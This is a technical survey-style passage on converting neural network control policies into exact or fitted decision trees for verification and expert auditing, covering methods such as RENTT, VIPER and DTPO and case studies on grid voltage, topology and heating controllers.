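In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm that converts policies with a fixed list of actions into trees. They prove by induction over the network's layers that the tree chooses the same action as the network for every input. They call it a soft decision tree because each node applies a smooth S-shaped function to a weighted sum and compares the result with 0.5. The function exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive, so the tree behaves like one with ordinary oblique splits.

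At each node, the algorithm looks for a ReLU unit that is on for some of the inputs reaching the node and off for others, and splits on that unit. Once every unit's state is fixed, it checks whether more than one action can still have the highest score. If so, it splits on the difference between two scores; otherwise, the node becomes a leaf with a single action. The algorithm makes all of these checks by solving linear programs, and it never creates a test whose result is already certain.

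Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit, ReLU(x1), and three actions with scores of 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x1). If x1 is at most 0, the hidden unit is off and action 1 has the highest score. If x1 is positive, the policy chooses action 1 up to x1 = 0.001 and action 3 above that. The tree has three leaves, but two of them choose action 1, so the policy chooses action 3 when x1 is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. With fixed actions, the number of leaves can therefore make a policy look more complicated than it is.

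Chang and colleagues converted controllers for Mountain Car and for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Each conversion took less than 60 seconds. The networks were small. Those in their verification tests include a Mountain Car controller with two hidden layers of 32 units and a CartPole controller with two hidden layers of 8 units.

They then tested whether the trees made formal verification easier. For Mountain Car, they tried to verify that a car starting at rest between positions −0.11 and −0.1 reaches the top of the hill within a given number of steps. One approach encodes the entire run as a single logical problem, with a copy of the controller for every step. Even with the one-unit network, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for runs of more than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it took that long only for runs of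 more than 64 steps. For CartPole, the solver failed on runs of more than 10 steps with every controller.

A step-by-step approach worked better. It draws a rectangle around the states the system can have reached and starts the next stretch from that rectangle. The rectangles contain some states the system never reaches, and this error builds up over time, but each problem stays small. Chang and colleagues used this method to analyse runs of 200 steps for Mountain Car and 25 for CartPole. The trees were up to 21 times faster to verify for Mountain Car and up to twice as fast for CartPole, and the advantage grew with the number of layers.

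Computing an action from the tree takes longer as the network gets deeper, so Chang and colleagues suggest using the network to choose actions and the tree for verification. Because the two are exactly equivalent, any property proved for the tree also holds for the network. A property proved for an approximate tree might not hold for the network on inputs where the two disagree.

### How the number of regions grows

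A network with 64 hidden ReLU units has 2^64 conceivable on/off patterns, or about 18 quintillion, but geometry makes most of them impossible when the policy has few inputs.

With two inputs, the border where a first-layer unit switches on is a straight line in the plane. A new line adds one piece to the plane, plus another for every line it crosses. Thirty-two lines therefore make at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces, although 32 units have more than four billion patterns. For *n* units and *d* inputs, the maximum is

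C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* units. A second layer can cut each of these pieces again in the same way, so two layers of 32 units make at most 529² regions, about 280,000. The table gives the corresponding maximum for larger networks and more inputs.

| Inputs | Two hidden layers of 32 units | Two hidden layers of 256 units |
|---|---|---|
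| 2 | 280,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 1.7 billion | 3 × 10^16 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^34 |

The size bound that Chang and colleagues prove for their trees has the same form. They stress that it is polynomial in the width of the layers, which is true when the number of inputs, layers and actions is fixed. But the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 16 if there are two inputs and by about a million if there are ten. The bound also doubles with each additional action, because the tree may need extra splits to compare the scores.

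Trained policies can have far fewer regions than these maximums. The voltage controller has ten inputs but only two regions within its limits. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* reports that some non-linear networks behaved as a single linear formula on their data, which suggests that the networks were larger than the task required. As the theory predicts, Chang and colleagues' trees grew faster for CartPole, which has four inputs, than for Mountain Car, which has two.

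This evidence is encouraging for small controllers, but it offers little basis for predicting the tree size for a policy with several hundred units and a wide range of admitted inputs. For such a policy, the only way to learn the size of the tree may be to start the conversion and see whether it finishes. If it does not finish, an auditor can narrow the input limits and try again. The resulting tree is still exact within those limits, but it covers fewer situations, so the difficulty becomes justifying the assumption that it covers every input the policy can meet.

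### Building only the branches that data reach

RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation) takes a different approach to the size problem by running a data set through the network, recording the on/off patterns that occur, and building branches only for those patterns. It calculates each branch's effective weights in much the same way as NN2EQCDT. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (November 2025) presents the algorithm and its proofs.

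The savings are very large. The paper compares RENTT with ECDT, the exact algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues, on three small classification data sets.

| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Run time grows with the number of hidden units to the power of | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Memory grows with the number of hidden units to the power of | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Projected run time for 10,000 hidden units | 3 to 30 minutes | more than 10^57 seconds |
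| Projected memory for 10,000 hidden units | 31 to 630 GB | more than 10^23 GB |

The figures for 10,000 units are extrapolated from lines fitted to smaller networks, and the test computer had 96 GB of memory. In the same paper's experiments on explaining predictions, most networks had 12 hidden units and the largest had 96. The exact figure projected for ECDT is unreliable, because a full tree can double in size with every added unit and no fixed power can describe that growth for long. The projection does show that building the whole tree is infeasible at that scale.

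A RENTT tree grows slowly largely because it cannot have more leaves than the data set has samples. Iris, one of the three data sets, describes 150 flowers, so its tree has at most 150 leaves, however large the network is. The leaves match the network exactly, but the tree omits every pattern that no sample produced.

The paper acknowledges that the tree has no path for a new input that triggers an unseen pattern, so someone has to go back to the original network to add one. It also notes that removing only the impossible patterns would keep the tree exact for unseen inputs, but would take much more time and memory. NN2EQCDT and the algorithm by Chang and colleagues both use this slower, more memory-intensive approach.

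An audit for failures that nobody has thought of also needs the full tree. The branches missing from a RENTT tree belong to situations absent from the data, and a policy is likely to behave strangely in unusual situations. A conversion method with "exact" in its title may drop branches because no input can follow them or because no sample did, and an auditor has to find out which.

Each node of a RENTT tree records which training samples passed through it, so an auditor can find the leaves that only a few samples reached. The network had little training data in those regions, so these leaves deserve a closer look even if their outputs seem ordinary.

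### Activation functions other than ReLU

The equivalence requires only that each unit's activation function, which the unit applies to its weighted sum, consist of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, has two pieces like ReLU and gives a tree of the same shape. A function with more pieces gives each test more than two outcomes, which makes the tree larger. Ten units with eight pieces each have about a billion patterns, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLU units.

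Smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid have no straight pieces. If tanh occurs only at the output, the tree can stop just before it and stay exact, as Logemann and Veith do for their voltage controller. If the hidden units use tanh, the conversion has to replace each curve with a chain of straight segments. Using more segments makes the replacement more accurate but multiplies the number of patterns.

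The resulting tree is an approximation, but unlike a tree fitted to samples, its error has a limit that holds for every input. Suppose the two hidden units of the worked example used tanh, and the segments stayed within 0.01 of the true curve. The output weights are 2 and −4, so the tree's output would be wrong by at most 0.06. An auditor interested in policy outputs of at least 0.8 could trace the tree's outputs of at least 0.74 and would miss none, though there would be some false alarms. In networks with several hidden layers, the errors pass from layer to layer and the limit becomes looser.

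Another option is to convert the network before training it. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, encode the policy network as an equivalent set of linear control policies and then train those. They argue that the usual practice of transforming a network after training to make it easier to verify leads to large overestimates, and therefore to inaccurate verification results. Their approach doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished network, but the owner of a future policy could adopt it.

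### Policies given as a table of states

When the environment has a limited number of states, an auditor can get an exact tree without looking inside the network. The auditor runs the policy once in every state, records each action in a table, and grows a tree until it reproduces every row. This works for networks with any activation function and for policies that don't use a network, such as the tables produced by formal synthesis, which computes a controller from a mathematical model of the system.

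An invented thermostat observes the temperature in whole degrees from 15 to 24 and whether the room is occupied, so its table has 20 rows. If the policy heats an occupied room below 20 degrees and an empty room below 16, a tree with three tests and four leaves reproduces the whole table. All the tests are axis-parallel, which makes the tree much easier to read than one derived from a network's weights.

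Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2023) write in *Algebraically explainable controllers* that decision trees often give small, understandable controllers for discrete systems, but that complex continuous dynamics remain a challenge. The thermostat shows part of the reason. Its table has no row for 19.5 degrees, so a tree that heats an occupied room at or below 19 degrees and one that heats it at or below 19.5 degrees both match all 20 rows but give different outputs at 19.5. A tree built from a table is exact for the listed states, but its behaviour between them depends on where the algorithm placed the splits.

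A finer table narrows the gaps between entries, but with ten voltages it quickly becomes too long. For continuous observations, building the tree from the network's weights is more promising because it covers all the values in between.

### The limits of exact conversion in 2025 and 2026

Exact conversion currently works for small policies with ReLU-like units and a modest number of inputs. Logemann and Veith write that their methods still need evaluation on larger observation spaces and on more inputs and outputs. The available code for RENTT handles only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. The accompanying proofs also cover convolutional and recurrent networks.

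These methods cannot handle images because images have too many inputs. With two inputs, nearly all the patterns of 32 units are geometrically impossible. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and when inputs outnumber units, the borders can cross in every combination, so a single layer of 32 units can have all 4.3 billion patterns. Networks for images also have far more units. A convolutional layer that slides one 3-by-3 filter over this image has 676, each with its own level in the tree. Max pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest value in a small patch, requires six pairwise comparisons for a patch of four values if the tree records their full ranking.

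Limiting each input to a range helps little when the policy takes images, because the allowed pixel values mostly combine into visual noise. Nobody has a short list of inequalities that separates real images from the rest, so an exact tree would have to cover all that noise. Ranges describe the inputs of a grid controller fairly well, since a voltage between 0.8 and 1.2 p.u. is plausible.

The tree for a policy with memory can become very deep even when the policy has few inputs. In a recurrent network, the units feed their outputs back into the network at the next time step, so the tree needs a separate level for each unit at each step. With 32 recurrent units and 100 steps, the tree has 3,200 levels. The unknown-unknowns claim in Logemann's thesis is limited to feed-forward networks, whose trees do not grow with the number of steps.

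A tree with linear tests and linear formulas cannot exactly reproduce a modern language model, however large the tree is. The model's attention layers multiply numbers computed from the input by other numbers computed from the input, and these products are not linear in the input even when the pattern of active and inactive units is fixed.

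## Trees fitted to samples of a policy's behaviour

If an auditor lacks the network's weights, or an exact tree would be too large to build, they can instead fit a tree to recorded pairs of observations and actions. This works for policies of any size and with any activation function, but it puts in doubt the audit's first two premises, that the tree computes what the policy computes and that its regions cover every input the policy can receive.

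### How an algorithm learns a tree from samples

The usual algorithm, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), starts with all the samples in one group. It tries thresholds on every variable, keeps the split that leaves the actions in the two new groups least mixed, and then splits each group the same way. It stops at a limit the user sets, such as a maximum depth or number of leaves. Each leaf outputs the most common action among its samples or, if the actions are setpoints, their average.

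The simplest way to get samples is to record the trained policy as it runs, but trees trained on such recordings can be poor controllers. For example, a policy that balances a pole well rarely lets it lean far, so the recordings contain few examples of this. Eventually the tree makes a small mistake, the pole leans further than it ever did in the recordings, and the tree's training data contains no examples of how to recover.

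Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this problem in an algorithm called VIPER, which also collects samples where the tree goes. It works in rounds:

1. Run the network in the first round, and the latest tree in later rounds, and record the observations that come up.
2. Label each observation with the action the network would take there.
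3. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new tree.

When a tree lets the pole lean too far, the next tree learns from the network's corrections. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

An older method called DAgger already worked in such rounds. VIPER adds a weight for each observation *s*,

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from *s* onwards and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action *a* first. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. Suppose V is 100 when the pole is upright, and the worst push would reduce this to 99. The weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, V might be 90 and the worst push might leave only 5, for a weight of 85. VIPER draws its training samples in proportion to these weights, so the tree spends its splits on situations where mistakes are expensive.

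To get a perfect score on a version of the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes with VIPER and one of 7,967 nodes with DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that plain distillation does about as well as VIPER for small trees.

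VIPER's weights can hinder an audit because they reflect only how much reward a bad action would lose. If the reward hardly depends on the action in some situation, VIPER almost never samples that situation, even if the policy's action there damages equipment and the designers forgot to penalise the damage.

### Choosing where to sample

Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, compared three ways of collecting samples on seven standard control tasks. They used 30,000 samples for each method and trained trees of every depth from 1 to 10. The table gives their results for oblique trees. The last column is the sum of the smallest depths that solved each task, counting 10 for a task that no tree solved.

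| Source of the observations | Tasks solved | Sum of smallest depths |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own runs | 5 of 7 | 37 |
| Random points in a box around those runs | 5 of 7 | 35 |
| The network's runs, then the tree's own runs | 7 of 7 | 18 |

The iterative method in the last row resembles VIPER without the weights. It solved Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs, using a depth-2 tree with 31 parameters, compared with 9,797 in the network. This depended on oblique splits, since the same method solved only five tasks with axis-parallel splits.

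Both simpler methods failed because of the observations they used. A successful network stays near its goal most of the time, so its recordings contain thousands of nearly identical observations and none from the regions it has learned to avoid. Random points in a box do cover those regions, but some of them are impossible. For example, a pendulum observation contains both the cosine and the sine of the pendulum's angle, and two numbers chosen independently usually don't match any angle.

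The box method also did badly on Mountain Car, and Engelhardt and colleagues found the reason by plotting the network's action for every position and velocity. The network had learned a needlessly complicated pattern, which included accelerating to the right in a region that its own runs never entered. Random samples from this region trained the tree on what the researchers call "wrong" actions. The iterative method never sampled the region, so it produced a simpler tree that performed slightly better than the network.

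Leaving out the patch is an advantage for someone who wants a good controller, but an auditor wants to know about it, because it is strange behaviour in a situation that normal operation doesn't produce. Of the methods tested, the one that made the best trees was also the one that left this behaviour out.

### A grid controller distilled in 2026

In June 2026, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* reported results for a larger problem. The controller relieves overloaded lines by changing how the grid's elements connect at the substations, not by setting voltages. The simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and the controller chooses from 219 actions.

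The researchers first trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They then ran it and kept only the stressed situations, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each of these situations, they sampled three actions using the probabilities the network assigned to each one. They trained a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18 on this data.

The tree chose the network's most probable action in 78.3% of the test situations and one of its three most probable actions in 99.9%. The researchers then let both controllers run the grid for 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks.

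| | No control | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 |
| Mean number of five-minute steps survived | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 |
| Episodes that lasted all three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 |

The tree was clearly the better controller. The paper suggests that the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation. The training data also concentrated on moments when decisions matter.

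The tree is much less convincing as a description of the network. Its most likely action differs from the network's in more than one test situation in five. The network used 149 different actions in the stressed situations, but a tree with 100 leaves can show at most 100, so an auditor relying on it would conclude that the network never takes the other 49 or more. Some of these may be unlikely actions that came up only because the researchers sampled at random, but an audit for overlooked failures needs to find rare actions.

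The two controllers also respond to different inputs. The researchers shuffled the values of each input and measured how much the decisions changed. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on which element was connected to which busbar. An engineer reading the tree will therefore often see conditions that don't drive the network, even where both choose the same action.

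### Agreement, reward and behaviour

A fitted tree can agree with the policy on sampled observations, earn the same reward, or behave the same way everywhere. Only behaving the same way everywhere is enough for the audit's first premise, but papers usually measure agreement on samples, reward, or both. Engelhardt and colleagues, for example, use the tree's average reward to measure its fidelity in the regions that matter for solving the task.

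High agreement with a policy doesn't guarantee a similar reward. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side exit near the left end leads to a large reward, and the right end has a slightly smaller one. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always walks left differs from it at only one step but misses the exit and earns nothing, while one that always walks right differs at nearly every step and earns almost the maximum.

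A tree can also get more reward by imitating the network less closely. On the continuous-action version of Mountain Car, Engelhardt and colleagues got the best results from a tree of depth 1. Deeper trees copied the network's imperfections more accurately, so their reward slowly fell towards the network's.

Two policies can earn the same reward and still behave differently. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must stop a ball from falling past it, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. The network and the tree both got a perfect score, averaged over 50 games. The researchers then used a solver to check every start within set limits, and it found one from which the tree can lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The network did not have this fault, but the researchers note that they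 could not tell whether it had others.

Someone auditing the network with this tree would have raised a false alarm, which is easy to correct by running the network from the same starting position. But if the network has a fault that the tree doesn't, the tree gives the auditor no reason to look for it. A fitted tree is therefore useful for finding possible faults in a policy, but it cannot show that the policy has none.

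### How harm disappears from a fitted tree

Suppose 1,000 samples of the voltage controller's behaviour end up in one leaf. In 990 of them, the controller did nothing, and in the other 10 it injected 0.6 MVar when the voltage was already too high. The leaf's output is "do nothing" if the tree uses the most common action, and 0.006 MVar if it uses the average. An auditor who wants to know when the controller injects more than 0.5 MVar, and searches for leaves that output more than that, will miss this one either way, although its output matches or nearly matches the controller's action in 99% of its samples.

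CART could separate the 10 samples with another split, but a limit on the number of leaves makes this unlikely. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the actions. Multiplied by the number of samples, it comes to 19.8 for this leaf and 180 for a leaf with 900 samples of one harmless action and 100 of another. An algorithm that splits wherever it can reduce this number most will usually split the second leaf first, because it has no information about which action is dangerous. VIPER's weights could lead CART to separate the 10 samples, but only if the reward depends strongly on the action in those situations.

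The tree for the grid controller seems to contain a very mixed leaf. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and is labelled action 147. In the stressed situations, the network chose action 147 about 2,700 times and action 67 about 1,540 times, so there were at least 4,240 samples. If both sets of figures describe the same data, the leaf holds at least 3,800 samples, and the network chose action 147 in no more than 71% of them. An engineer reading the leaf would see only "action 147" and not this mixture, some of which comes from the random draws.

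Some methods deliberately merge rare actions to keep the result readable. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) builds a different kind of tree, which shows the sequences of actions a policy may take from one starting situation. At each step, the algorithm groups the simulated runs by the most frequent actions and assigns leftover runs to the closest group. It stops following a branch that too few runs have reached. The user can demand a closer match to the policy, but the tree then needs more branches.

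Harm can also be missing from the samples altogether. If a policy misbehaves in a region that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the observations it meets, the probability that *n* independent samples all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n.

If a policy enters a region of its input space once in every 10,000 decisions, 10,000 independent samples have a 37% chance of missing that region. With 30,000 samples, the number that Engelhardt and colleagues used, the chance is 5%. If the policy had 20 separate regions of this size, 30,000 samples would miss at least one of them about 64% of the time. These figures understate the risk, because successive observations from a run resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so it would enter such a region about ten times a year. Even if the samples include one or two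 observations from the region, the tree can still get the region wrong, because each leaf outputs the most common action among its samples.

More samples don't help if the recorded runs never enter the region. In the earlier worked example, where d = x1 − x2, the output rises as 2d up to d = 0.5 and is at least 0.8 only when d is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose d stays below 0.3 while the auditor records the policy, so that the highest recorded output is just under 0.6. A fitted tree might have a leaf that covers every d above 0.2 and predicts 0.5, the average of the recorded outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. On new samples from the same runs, this leaf is never wrong by more than 0.1. But at d = 0.5, the policy outputs 1 and the tree still predicts 0.5. An auditor relying on this tree to find outputs of at least 0.8 would conclude that there are none.

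The second premise appears to hold for this tree because its regions leave no gaps, but the last leaf covers most of its region only because nothing in the training data led the algorithm to split it. A RENTT tree has no path for an unseen pattern, so the auditor can tell that something is missing. A fitted tree gives an output for every input without showing how many samples, if any, support it. An auditor who has the training data should therefore record the range of inputs that each leaf's samples cover, and treat the rest of the leaf's region as unexamined.

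Random inputs would reveal the band quickly, because it covers 10% of the square. Random inputs are less useful with ten voltages. If a fault appears only when five of the voltages each lie in a particular tenth of their range, it occupies 1/100,000 of the input box, and 30,000 random inputs have a 74% chance of missing it.

### Using the tree as the controller

A simple reply to these objections is to deploy the tree and discard the network. The tree the expert reads is then the policy itself, so the first premise holds by definition, and the second holds because the tree's regions cover every input. Bad sampling may still produce a bad controller, but an auditor can find its faults by reading the tree.

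Bastani and colleagues did this with their simplified Pong. After the solver found the losing start, they identified a region where the tree took a clearly poor action and added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. The solver then proved that, under their assumptions about the ball's speed and starting position, the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

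However, a new controller may perform worse than the old one or need a tree too large to read. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 points compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Small trees that imitate a network can fail badly because the network's strategy doesn't fit into a small tree.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani et al., 2021) demonstrates this with a three-lane road. The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes that each subtract 5 points. A network with no size limit learns to weave between the potholes. A small tree trained to imitate the network also weaves, but has too few leaves to store where the potholes are. A tree trained directly under the same size limit learns to stay in the first lane.

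Their method adds extra actions to the task, each of which tests whether one input is above some value. The agent sees only the results of these tests, not the inputs, and receives a small penalty for each test. Any policy it learns is therefore a decision tree, even though a neural network does the learning. On a production-planning task, the resulting trees got about the same reward as VIPER's, but their average depth was about 4 instead of 6. On the driving task, the best variant scored 49.2 points out of about 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER, and another variant scored 45.4 with trees that had little more than a single test.

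Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, object that the extra actions make the learning problem harder and limit the method to very simple tasks. Their algorithm, SYMPOL, adjusts a tree's thresholds, choice of variables and actions by gradient descent, the technique used to train neural networks. The tree chooses the actions throughout training, so no later conversion can change its behaviour. Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL performs about as well as full-size models in most of their test environments, with trees averaging only 50 nodes.

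Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, measure in more detail how much performance is lost when a tree replaces a neural network. Their algorithm, DTPO, runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, calculates which actions did better than expected, and fits a new tree that makes those actions more likely. They compared DTPO on 17 tasks with VIPER and with neural networks trained by two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. Each tree had at most 16 leaves. The table shows the average return on six of the tasks, where higher is better.

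| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole, starting with the pole hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Crossing a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Crossing a dangerous three-dimensional grid | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

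Across all 17 tasks, the better tree beat the better network on four, tied with it on two and lost on eleven. Many of the differences were small, and each average comes from only three training runs. But the choice of tree method sometimes made a large difference. VIPER imitates a DQN network, so it failed on the three-dimensional grid where DQN failed, while DTPO did badly on the slippery grid. This is a good reason to train a tree in several ways before deploying one.

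Larger trees recover some of the lost performance. Vos and Verwer found that four leaves were nearly enough for the best result on CartPole, and 16 on Pendulum. For the version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down, they report 64 leaves in one place and 128 in another. They chose tasks whose inputs have a clear meaning and excluded image-based ones, so their results are little guide to how much performance a tree would lose on images.

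Deploying a tree also doesn't help an auditor judge a network already in use. For a new controller on a small problem, the loss in performance seems small, and the grid results suggest that a tree can sometimes be an improvement. The owner still has to examine leaves that training seldom or never reached. Methods such as DTPO improve a policy only in the situations it encounters, so the action in such a leaf may be largely accidental. A deployed tree will take that action whenever it reaches the leaf, but an expert can see the action by reading the tree.

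## What experts have found by reading tree policies

An expert who reads a leaf sees an action and the conditions that trigger it. To call the action harmful, the expert also needs to know the right action under those conditions. In an audit, a harmful behaviour is therefore an action that is wrong for its conditions by the expert's standard.

By this definition, no action is harmful in itself. A heating setpoint of 23 degrees suits a cold room but not an overheated one. The standard also has to come from outside the policy. The reward is a poor standard because training has already fitted the policy to it, and it omits any harm the designers forgot to penalise. In the published cases, the standards range from a temperature rule that a computer can check to an engineer's sense of how a car should change gear.

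### The weights of a voltage controller

Logemann and Veith read the tree of a grid voltage controller they had trained on a standard test grid published by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The exact tree has two regions, and nearly all the simulated observations fall into the same one, so they looked in that region's weights for a strategy that a grid engineer would recognise.

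| Bus | Weight for reactive power | Weight for active power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.006 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −0.010 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.019 | −0.005 |
| 6 | −0.010 | 0.001 |
| 7 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| 8 | 0.007 | −0.006 |
| 9 | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| 10 | −0.013 | 0.003 |
| 11 | 0.018 | −0.004 |

Bus 5, where the inverter is, has the largest weight for reactive power. Logemann and Veith compare this with a simple conventional controller, which observes only the voltage at its own bus, and conclude that the agent has learned to identify its own bus. They attribute the large weight of bus 2 to its position near the transformer, where it strongly influences voltages across the whole feeder.

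The weights only weakly support this reading. Bus 5 leads buses 2 and 11 by only 0.001, and Logemann and Veith don't explain the weight of bus 11. They note that the voltages at all the buses follow very similar curves, so training can shift weight between buses with little effect on the output, and a lead of 0.001 could easily be an accident. The reading also fails if the inverter is at bus 4, as one of the paper's plots shows, because that bus has a weight of −0.010. One test would be to retrain the agent with the inverter at a different bus. If the reading is right, the largest weight should move with the inverter. Logemann and Veith do not report such a test, or a reading of the tree by anyone else.

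The controller also hardly reacts to the grid. Over the simulated period, its reactive power setpoint stays between about 0.735 and 0.743 MVar, a range of roughly 1%, and its active power setpoint varies by about 0.0003 MW. The ten weights for reactive power add up to 0.030, so if every voltage rose by 0.05 p.u., the raw output would rise by only 0.0015. An engineer could describe this policy quite accurately as "always request 0.74 MVar". The controller may react more strongly to inputs outside the narrow limits.

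To judge whether a constant 0.74 MVar is harmful, an expert has to know whether a positive setpoint means absorbing or injecting reactive power. An exact tree gives the policy's output but not this sign convention. The voltages in the controlled grid are all above nominal, and a droop controller would absorb reactive power at those levels. If a positive setpoint means absorption, the policy does the same. But Logemann and Veith describe the setpoints as controlling what the inverter feeds in. If a positive setpoint means injection, the policy raises voltages that are already too high, which is the fault in leaf C of the invented tree at the start. Assuming a positive scaling factor, the policy would also respond in the wrong direction, because the setpoint would rise with the voltage. The paper compares the policy with a conventional controller by which bus it observes most closely, and doesn't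 discuss the sign.

### Agents that attack and defend a grid

The usual standard doesn't work for the attacking agent in Logemann's 2023 thesis, because the agent's task is to cause harm. Logemann instead looked for strategies that nobody had expected. He reports that the tree can rule them out, which confirmed that the attacker behaved as its designers thought it did. Logemann developed the method and read the tree himself, and the thesis's abstract mentions no check by a second reader and no test with a deliberately hidden strategy.

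In Einblicke, Veith describes a later experiment in which an attacking agent and an operating agent train against each other. The researchers gave the attacker knowledge from industry partners about conditions that strain a real grid, and the operator had to find a counter-strategy. After several rounds, the researchers looked at the operator's decision tree and, in Veith's words, saw that "the strategy indeed made sense". The article gives no example of a sensor threshold that failed this check. Two grid companies, Wiener Netze and Netze BW, took part in the wider work, but it is unclear from the article whether their engineers read any trees. Veith considers tests on a real grid hardly feasible for now, so the only evidence that the strategy works comes from simulation.

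The same team also uses trees to detect forgetting. A network that trains on new situations can lose what it learned about old ones, so the agent compares its current decisions with the rules in its earlier trees and trains on the old data again if they disagree. This check needs no human reader. Because it only compares the agent with its own past behaviour, it can detect that a good rule has disappeared but not that a rule was bad from the start.

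### A heating controller with 88 wrong leaves

In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) used a much more explicit standard to check a controller for heating and cooling. They started with a common type of controller that learns a model of how a building warms and cools, tries random sequences of setpoints in the model, and uses the best one. Because the search is random, the controller can respond differently to the same weather. At one moment in a test, it was more than 10% likely to choose the lowest heating setpoint it used, 15 degrees, and also more than 10% likely to choose the highest, 22 degrees.

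An and colleagues ran this controller many times on each sampled situation, recorded the setpoint it chose most often, and fitted a tree to the results with CART. The tree's six inputs are the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people present, and each leaf holds a setpoint. The tree would run the building in place of the original controller, so any fault in the tree would affect how the building is run.

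For occupied hours, they wrote down two rules about rooms outside the comfort range, which in winter is 20 to 23.5 degrees. The setpoint has to be below the current room temperature if the room is too warm, and above it if the room is too cold. The rules fix only the direction because the right amount depends on how fast the temperature is changing, and an extreme setpoint could push the temperature past the other end of the range.

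A program then checks the leaves. It combines the tests on each leaf's path into a box with one interval for each input. If the box covers rooms that are too warm or too cold, the program checks the leaf's setpoint against the rule. Suppose a leaf applies to rooms between 17 and 19 degrees and has a setpoint of 18. A room at 18.5 degrees is too cold, but this setpoint would trigger no heating there, so the leaf fails. The program changes the setpoint of a failed leaf to the middle of the comfort range.

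| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected for rooms that are too warm | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected for rooms that are too cold | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated chance that a comfortable room stays comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

In Tucson, about one leaf in 19 would have failed to call for heat in a cold room. An and colleagues don't explain why. The fault could come from the original controller's random choices or from the fitting of the tree. The researchers also sampled situations close to those in the historical data, so leaves for unusual conditions may have been fitted to few samples.

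The last row of the table comes from a different check. No simple rule determines the right setpoint when a room is already comfortable, so An and colleagues drew sample situations and used the learned building model to predict whether the room would still be comfortable one step later. This gives an estimate, whereas the check of the leaves is meant to give a guarantee.

The guarantee depends on how the program selects leaves. In the algorithm as printed, it tests a leaf only if the leaf's whole box lies outside the comfort range. A leaf for rooms between 19 and 21 degrees would go untested, although it determines what happens in a room at 19.5 degrees. The paper's text describes the selection more broadly, as finding every leaf that can apply to a room outside the comfort range, and the actual program may do this. A safe version would split the example leaf at 20 degrees and test the colder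 part.

The experts supplied the two rules, and the program checked all 1,646 leaves against them, so no one had to read every leaf. The check finds only violations of those rules. It would not flag a leaf that wastes energy by heating an empty building.

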